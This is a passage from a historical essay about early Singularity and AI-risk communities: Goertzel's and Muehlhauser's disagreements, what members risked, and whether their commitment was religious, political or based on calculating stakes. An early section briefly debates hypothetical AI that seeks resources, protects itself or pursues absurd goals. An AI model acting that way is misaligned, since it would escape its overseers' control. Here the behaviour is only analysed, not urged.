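This is a good reason for caution. Testing early systems, as Goertzel proposed, would expose some of those bugs, but good behaviour in a weak machine does not show that a powerful one will be safe, as Yudkowsky had argued against Hibbard.

A third commenter rejected the choice between building and waiting for a proof. The commenter wrote that a wide range of precautions lay in between, and that a complete proof would be as likely to contain errors as the program itself. But the commenter also wrote that researchers should take more care, since they normally published everything and took no safety precautions.

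The Institute's official reply came from Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director after it hired him in September 2011. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) begins by listing what both men seemed to believe: that technology could prevent involuntary death, that AGI would probably arrive in the twenty-first century, and that it would completely transform the world. They also seemed to agree that AGI might destroy humanity or be the best thing that had ever happened, and that a good outcome would require careful effort. By then Goertzel had been trying to build AGI for some fifteen years, while the Institute's researchers did no practical work on it.

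Muehlhauser largely conceded the complaint about missing arguments, writing, "I have the same complaint." He wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had published a formal analysis ten years earlier, instead of leaving it to Chalmers, who wrote one after speaking at the 2009 Summit. Muehlhauser had since co-written two papers that explained the basics.

Goertzel was not satisfied. He agreed with most of one of the papers, but said it argued only that AGI was likely, could lead to an intelligence explosion, and could be disastrous if nobody controlled it. He called this "plain vanilla Singularitarianism". The paper did not claim that AGI without a proof of safety would almost certainly kill everyone. Michael Anissimov had promised to write up that argument for him but had not done so. Goertzel suspected that the Institute's staff either would find large holes in the argument when they tried to write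 it up, or already sensed them.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about whether a superintelligence could have an absurd goal, such as rearranging every molecule in the universe into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought it could, and that it would have no reason to change a goal it was successfully pursuing. Goertzel guessed that real minds are never driven entirely by explicit goals, so an intelligent machine that interacted with the world would drift away from such a stupid one. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, and said Muehlhauser had none for the opposite view. Even if Goertzel was right, AGI would not necessarily be safe, because a machine could drift away from good goals too.

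In April, Goertzel and Muehlhauser discussed the argument that almost any powerful AI would seek resources and protect itself, because both would help with nearly any goal. Goertzel had objected that the argument assumed many AIs competing with one another. Muehlhauser replied in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) that it required no such competition, and he preferred Bostrom's version of it.

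AI has since developed more through gradual progress, as Goertzel forecast, than through a takeoff by one unnoticed machine. Researchers have been able to study a long series of increasingly capable systems, as he hoped. But he expected humanity to decide together what to do with the results, and so far a few companies have made most of those decisions.

### What they risked

The cautious and the builders cannot be separated simply by how much money they had. In 2001 Goertzel was an unemployed father of three, constantly phoning people to ask for funding. In 2002 Yudkowsky was prepared to use up his savings to keep working. By 2012 the Institute could pay people to think about AI full-time, and Goertzel pointed out that he could not afford to do the same. With a mortgage and his children's college fees to pay, he spent much of his time on ordinary commercial AI.

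Voss had already built one successful company before he tried to build an artificial mind, which presumably made failure financially easier to bear. Thiel's gifts were very large for the Institute but small relative to his wealth. Legg had a doctorate that would have helped him find other work, and the company he co-founded made him prominent in his field.

Yudkowsky lost standing among people building AGI when he decided to wait, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Goertzel kept building, which hurt his reputation with the Institute's admirers. After Webmind failed, Goertzel also feared that the wider world would remember him as the Charles Babbage of AI. Babbage, a nineteenth-century inventor, spent his life and fortune on a mechanical computer and never finished it.

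Goertzel and Yudkowsky devoted most of their careers to the Singularity, and they agreed that it could save or destroy humanity. They differed over how suddenly it would come and whether anyone could learn to make AI safe without building it. Because of these judgements, Yudkowsky dropped his plans to write code, while Goertzel kept looking for programmers.

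## Explanations of the commitment: religion, social movement or reasoning from high stakes

Most people who expected the Singularity did little about it, but some devoted their lives to it. Scholars, critics and members have explained this commitment in different ways. Some scholars and critics think the Singularity did for these people what religion does for others. Some study them as members of a political and social movement. Members themselves usually said they acted because they had worked out how much was at stake.

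Each explanation predicts different behaviour. If commitment met a religious need, it should grow after a bereavement or a fright and persist even if the arguments for it fail. If it came from belonging to a movement, people should commit when friends or a project draw them in, and their politics should affect what they work on. If it came from reasoning about the stakes, people should do more when they think their help makes more difference, and stop when they conclude it makes none.

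### The apocalyptic comparison

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books about robots and AI, especially those by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, with early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. He found three elements in both: alienation from the present world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies.

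In these books, the body keeps people from a better existence because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies, but technology will free the mind from it. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, added that both authors expected uploaded minds to live for ever in cyberspace and even to recreate the dead as simulations. They treated progress towards this future as inevitable, much as apocalyptic writers had treated God's plan. Maisonneuve (2010) wrote that the story ends with intelligence spreading through space and "waking all of creation from its long slumber".

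James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, made a similar comparison from inside transhumanism. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce had founded the association in 1998 as a more academic and politically varied alternative to the Extropians. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) called the Singularitarians a "millennialist spinoff sect". Millennialists expect a perfect age to replace the present order soon. According to Hughes, most Singularitarians expected to merge with superintelligence, along with other technically skilled people, while others might be left behind.

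Critics often call the Singularity "the Rapture of the nerds", mocking believers for expecting a miracle that favours people like themselves. In some Protestant teaching, the Rapture is Jesus taking believers up to heaven before the world's final troubles. SF Encyclopedia attributes a version of the phrase, "the Rapture for nerds", to a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. But the nerds in the novel turn out to be right, so even there the joke is not evidence that the event won't happen.

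The resemblance is real, but members of the lists disagreed about every feature of it.

| Feature of apocalyptic religion | Counterpart in writing about the Singularity | Members who did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| An imminent end to the present order | Superhuman intelligence within a few decades | Hanson expected fast growth from about 2150, and More doubted that change would be sudden |
| Salvation | A superintelligence that ends poverty and disease | Yudkowsky came to think that almost any superintelligence would kill everyone |
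| An elect | Enhanced or uploaded people who leave the rest behind | Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* excluded anyone who wanted this |
| The defeat of death | Uploading, or medicine designed by a superintelligence | Supporters of Aubrey de Grey hoped to defeat ageing without waiting for a Singularity |

Geraci took his examples mainly from Moravec and Kurzweil, not from the mailing lists. He also counted transhumanist groups as religious, using the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition requires no god, worship or faith, and is so broad that it might also cover a seminar on animal minds. Calling the groups religious also doesn't explain why subscribers differed in their commitment.

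### Waiting for the end or trying to bring it about

Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, connected belief with action more usefully. He argued that old habits of millennial thinking can distort people's judgement about risks to the whole species. He warned against four of these habits: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism, the belief that only a chosen person or group can save everyone.

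Fatalism and messianism have opposite effects on commitment. Fatalists think the outcome is settled and can wait for it, but people who think everything depends on a small group that includes them have a reason to give up everything else. Hughes thought most Singularitarians believed the technology would advance whatever people did, which could help explain why most of them did little. He classed Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute as messianic and called their plan to build a protective AI a form of magical thinking.

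This distinction fits the lists better than the general comparison with religion. But "messianic" mostly restates Yudkowsky's belief that a few people could decide the outcome, without explaining why he held it. If his technical claims about self-improving machines were right, a small group could be decisive, and believing so would not be magical thinking.

Hughes wanted people to keep the energy of millennial beliefs about technology while correcting for their biases. He did not want to discredit every hope or fear about technology by calling it millennial. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, welcomed this advice and restated it for his own church. In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, Cannon (2008) told readers to treat dark prophecies as warnings they could act on, and he saw a religious view of the future as a reason to work on it.

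### Carrico and the fear of death

Dale Carrico, a persistent critic of transhumanism, thought its followers had turned the attributes of God into engineering goals. His *A Superlative Schema* (2007) matched God's perfect knowledge with superintelligence, unlimited power with greatly increased abilities and very long life, and perfect goodness with superabundance, or limitless wealth. He believed a deep fear of human limits and chance drove people to these ideas. He called the organised believers a "Robot Cult" and wanted them to work with everyone else on science, health care and public investment.

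Carrico's scheme fits Yudkowsky's views of 1996 fairly well, when he expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to be ethical, but it fits his later views badly. God is good by definition, whereas from late 2002 Yudkowsky's central argument was that a superintelligence would be good only if its makers succeeded in a task nobody yet knew how to do. Superabundance is also an odd counterpart to goodness, because a machine could produce limitless wealth and share none of it.

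Some Extropians had already rejected the idea that they wanted literal immortality. A reader of Carrico's essay quoted a message to their list in which Damien Broderick complained about someone's "crypto-religious" definition of immortality. Broderick pointed out that any conscious being must consist of parts, and anything made of parts can break.

Another commenter defended thinking about the far future with an argument about expected benefits. People who must choose between preventing deaths among five-year-olds and among fifty-year-olds need to estimate how long each group would otherwise live. If everyone lives to 75, saving a five-year-old gains 70 years and saving a fifty-year-old gains 25. If the child instead has a one in ten chance of living another thousand years, the average gain rises to 163 years. A belief about future medicine can therefore affect a decision today without any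 religious feeling.

Carrico replied that he had nothing against foresight. He wanted forecasts to start from present problems and reflect the many different people with a stake in the outcome, instead of aiming at one ideal future. This is a sensible warning for anyone who wants to design a single machine to look after humanity. But he did not say whether the commenter's reasoning about the children was wrong.

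In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, published in the *New Statesman*, Gareth Watkins (2025) attributed Yudkowsky's career to the fear of death. He wrote that Yudkowsky had really always been writing "about and against death", rather than about whether AI would kill everyone, and quoted the message Yudkowsky wrote after his brother died in 2004.

That death cannot explain why Yudkowsky chose his life's work, because he had chosen it eight years earlier. He had also kept to it after concluding that the Singularity might kill him. He hated death, and wrote about it with more anger after 2004, but his fear of it did not determine his plans. Bereavement better explains the commitment of Giulio Prisco, who had read the lists for years but became active only after his mother died.

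Watkins also placed the founding of LessWrong before "Coding a Transhuman AI", which Yudkowsky had written by 1998, more than ten years before the website opened. The error matters because the essay explains a life by the order of its events.

### What the resemblance can show

According to Hughes, most Singularitarians angrily rejected the comparison with religion. He quoted a reply from Wikipedia that he assumed one of them had written. According to the reply, people would cause the Singularity, its outcome was uncertain and depended on what they did, believers would have no special privileges, and nobody would take revenge on unbelievers. Yudkowsky's circle held most of these views by 2004. But den Otter's club would have given its members such a privilege, and Kurzweil left little room for uncertainty.

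A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be true. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* distinguishes stories about the future that people value as symbols or entertainment from claims that should be judged on their literal plausibility. To refute a claim about self-improving machines, a critic has to show something about machines, not just about the motives of the person who made the claim.

In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci noted that no apocalyptic vision had yet come true, and asked why anyone should believe the latest ones. This is a fair argument for initially giving the Singularity a low probability. That probability can rise if the new forecast has evidence that the old ones lacked, and Geraci acknowledged that Moravec and Kurzweil pointed to real technical achievements. Someone who groups the Singularity with technology forecasts instead would start with a higher probability,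 because some of those forecasts have come true.

The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished technological predictions, which describe what will happen if people take certain steps, from prophecies, which describe events that people can do nothing to prevent. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places forecasts of the Singularity on the border between the two. Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would arrive before AI unless someone intervened was a technological prediction, while Kurzweil's description of the Singularity as humanity's destiny was closer to prophecy.

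Members also changed their minds. Yudkowsky gave up his belief that intelligence would make a machine moral, the most comforting part of his original view, and then reversed the Institute's policy. Someone who held that belief only for comfort would have had good reason to keep it. But religious thinkers revise their doctrines too, and Yudkowsky never seriously reconsidered whether the Singularity should be his life's work.

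### Politics and the question of who makes the future

Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, studied transhumanists' plans for cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence as ideas about politics. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, took her title from Yudkowsky's first essay on the subject. She distinguished three futures, each of which relies on a different liberal idea of how history moves:

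- In the Promethean future, individuals use technology to remake themselves, and their personal liberty has no fixed limit.
- In the spontaneous future, progress comes from markets, which bring together knowledge that no single person has.
- In the scalar future, people add up everyone's interests over a very long period and act rationally on the total.

These ideas would lead people who expected the same technology to commit to different things. A Promethean might arrange to be frozen after death or experiment with smart drugs. Someone who trusted markets might start a company or wait for other people's companies to succeed. Someone who added up interests over the long term would have a reason to donate to an organisation that reduces existential risk, even one that will never make a profit. A libertarian Extropian could therefore take the Singularity seriously and see no need for an institute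 to bring it about.

According to Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), More described extropianism as mainly "a micro-politics, a politics of individual behaviour" and rejected formal political organisations, including libertarian parties. Bostrom, by contrast, argued that states and other international bodies had to cooperate against existential risks, partly because nobody could expect to profit in the present from reducing them. Bell and Taillandier also found that most transhumanists, whether socialist or liberal, gave a special role to a scientific or economic elite. Yudkowsky's plan for a small team of exceptional programmers belongs to that tradition.

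This political reading can explain what people chose to work on, but it predicts less well who believed in the Singularity. Hughes suggested that the idea appealed to libertarians because, if technology advances inevitably, nobody needs government to achieve it. But in a survey of readers of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he and Bostrom had founded, he found that 58 per cent of radical leftists supported "singularitarianism", compared with 45 per cent of everyone else. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, suggested that the idea of a sudden break with the old order had long appealed to revolutionaries.

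Hughes took part in these disputes. He led the left wing of the transhumanist movement, and he wrote that libertarians and Singularitarians had pushed the left off the World Transhumanist Association's board in 2009. He may have been right to classify his rivals as a sect, but doing so also helped his side of the argument.

The Extropians had many of the ordinary signs of a movement. The Observer reported in 1995 that they had their own T-shirts, new names, special words, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake in which two people linked hands and reached upwards. These customs could make people feel that they belonged, but someone could take part in all of them without devoting any time or money to the Singularity.

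Jeffrey (2025), in *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, found a similar looseness in interviews with transhumanists. She concluded that the movement's flexibility brought very different people together but also caused it to fragment. The Extropians had also fragmented. According to More's comment on Roots of Progress, former members went on to run a cryonics organisation and create Bitcoin.

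### The belief that somebody will build it anyway

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by the Georgetown University political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini, examines how experts came to present advanced AI as inevitable. Fisher and Severini call people who expect advanced AI to transform society "transformationalists", and distinguish a strong view that the change is certain from a weak view that it is likely. They trace the transformationalists' pattern of argument to Vinge's 1993 paper, which combined accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion and competitors' desire to get ahead.

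A much older example dates from 1904, when the American historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal production to propose a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen. Kurzweil's version addresses the obvious objection that every technology eventually stops improving. He accepts that each one follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but argues that another then takes over and rises more steeply, so overall growth continues.

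Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly about history and philosophy, not the technology. People disagree about whether a machine can think, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether progress follows a regular path. This describes Kurzweil well but the 1998 debate only in part, because Yudkowsky argued from how a program might improve its own code. His claim was partly technical, though nobody could test it then.

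Their account adds a motive that the comparison with religion leaves out. Believing that AI is inevitable can make people hurry to build it before somebody else does, although it could also make them passive, as Hughes feared. When several groups reason this way, each group's haste confirms the others' belief. Legg's decision to help build AI fits this pattern.

### If so much was at stake, why did so few give?

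Members who gave a great deal usually explained it by the stakes. Taken literally, their reasoning should have persuaded far more people to give. Suppose that $100 given to an ordinary charity has a one in twenty chance of saving a life. In a world of six billion people, the same gift to the Singularity Institute would save more lives on average if it raised humanity's chance of survival by more than one part in 120 billion. Anyone who thought the Institute had a realistic chance of success might easily have estimated a larger effect than that. Yet in the spring of 2004 the Institute's bulletin recognised only eighteen people who had given money or time.

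The same $100 gift is worthless to someone who wants only to save their own life, because it improves their chance of survival by one part in 120 billion. The stakes therefore give people a strong reason to donate only if they also count everyone else's lives. A member who had joined the lists hoping to live for ever could reasonably keep the money.

Altruists also had good reasons to hesitate. Nobody could measure an effect that small or be sure it was positive. Finney, Legg and More had also given reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's dates, his cautious strategy and his claim that the Singularity would be sudden. People who shared these doubts could accept that the Singularity mattered enormously and still conclude that a donation would achieve nothing.

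The small number of donors does not refute the explanation from high stakes, but it does reveal a weakness in it. Depending on a person's guesses, the same calculation can justify giving everything or nothing. If historians infer a member's guesses only from what that member gave, the explanation will fit whatever the member did and so won't explain it. They need to know what members estimated before deciding how much to give.

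Hughes noticed the same puzzle in 2012 and asked why people who feared that AI might destroy humanity had rarely done more than "contribute a couple of dollars". He answered that the men attracted to these ideas had not grown up with guns or served in the army, that they saw the computer as their tool, and that they seldom lived near one another. The first part of this answer may explain why they did not attack laboratories, but not why they gave so little money. The last part is more helpful, because people who met only by email had no neighbours to notice whether they helped.

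Exposure to the ideas also seems to have had little effect by itself. Geraci surveyed hobbyist robot builders and found that 30 per cent had read at least one of the books he called apocalyptic. When he visited the robotics institute where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

### Who joined, who wrote and who is remembered

The records of the lists exaggerate the connection between belief and commitment. People who already took the Singularity seriously were more likely to join, committed members had more reason to write about it, and later readers have paid most attention to members who became famous.

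In *Transumanesimo e religioni*, Riccardo Campa (2026), a sociologist who has taken part in the transhumanist movement, writes that people who encounter a new movement normally examine its principles before deciding whether to join. Most people born into a religion, by contrast, belong to it long before they study its teachings. Many transhumanists examined their movement's principles by reading the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ. Campa's account fits SL4, where many subscribers already took the Singularity seriously when they joined. Reading before joining also makes the mailing lists look less like an inherited religion, though converts to a religion may study it first as well.

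The focus on famous members narrows the record further. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which announced a new interface for the archive, repeated eleven notable names from Wikipedia, including Julian Assange, Bostrom, Finney and Yudkowsky. If, for example, 1,000 of the main archive's roughly 2,000 authors had believed in the Singularity and 20 of them had devoted their careers to it, only 2 per cent of believers would have made that commitment. A historian who began with those 20 would find that belief came before commitment in every case, and could easily overlook the other 980 believers.

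Popular histories tend to start with famous people. Evans (2022), in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, begins with "a teenage supergenius" who joined a mailing list, and traces Bitcoin, effective altruism, several cults and the AI-risk movement back to that list. Another history, *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, begins with More and the Extropians. Watkins credits Yudkowsky with much of the thinking behind today's AI industry.

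Some of these connections are well documented, such as the one between Yudkowsky, Thiel and DeepMind. But a history that works backwards from successful projects leaves out the ideas that produced nothing, and can make a chain of introductions look like a single plan. The Extropians who worked on digital money did not do so to bring about the Singularity, and the fact that an AI company's founders once met people from these lists does not establish why they started the company.

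Yudkowsky published so much about his own reasons that all three explanations can be supported from his work. His search for the meaning of life and his anger at death can be cited as evidence of religion, his *Principles* read like the programme of a movement, and his "navigation" formula is a calculation of stakes. Finding support for all three in one man's work makes each seem better established than it is.

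### What surveys can add

Surveys reach people who never posted messages. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members several times, and more than 1,100 people took part in 2004 and 2005, according to *H+ and Religion* (Hughes, 2007). About 45 per cent of them lived in the United States. In the association's 2007 survey, two-thirds of respondents described themselves as atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, while a third reported some form of religion or spirituality. More than nine in ten expected progress to come from human effort rather than divine help.

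These answers do not settle the argument about religion, because a critic can call belief in the Singularity a faith whether most transhumanists are atheists or many are religious. The critic can say that it replaces the faith atheists lack and gives religious transhumanists a second one. Church membership is therefore the wrong thing to measure.

The surveys are more informative about belief in a sudden transformation, which was far from universal. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds 2008) reports that almost a third of respondents in 2007 expected new technology to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". In a later survey by Terasem, another transhumanist organisation, 56.5 per cent chose "accelerating progress, then Singularity" as their forecast for the next 50 to 100 years, according to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). These figures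 don't show a rise in belief, because the later survey described the change in milder terms, covered a longer period and had a different group of respondents.

In Hughes's 2013 survey, respondents' support for singularitarianism often did not match their forecasts. Only 52 per cent of supporters expected an abrupt worldwide change by 2050, and 31 per cent of non-supporters expected one too. Hughes compared these answers with respondents' politics, but not with what they had given or done.

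To help separate the three explanations, researchers would need to ask members how likely they thought the Singularity was, how much they thought their own help would change the outcome, and how many friends they had in the movement. They would then need to record what the same people gave over the following years. If giving rose and fell with members' estimates, reasoning about the stakes would be the better explanation. If people with the same estimates gave more when their friends did, social ties would matter more.

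The Singularity Institute's change from haste to caution provides another way to test these explanations. Donors who found Yudkowsky's new argument convincing could have supported both policies because of the same stakes, but any who kept giving without ever being convinced must have had some other reason, such as loyalty to him or to the group. Private letters from 2000 to 2004 might still show which donors were convinced.
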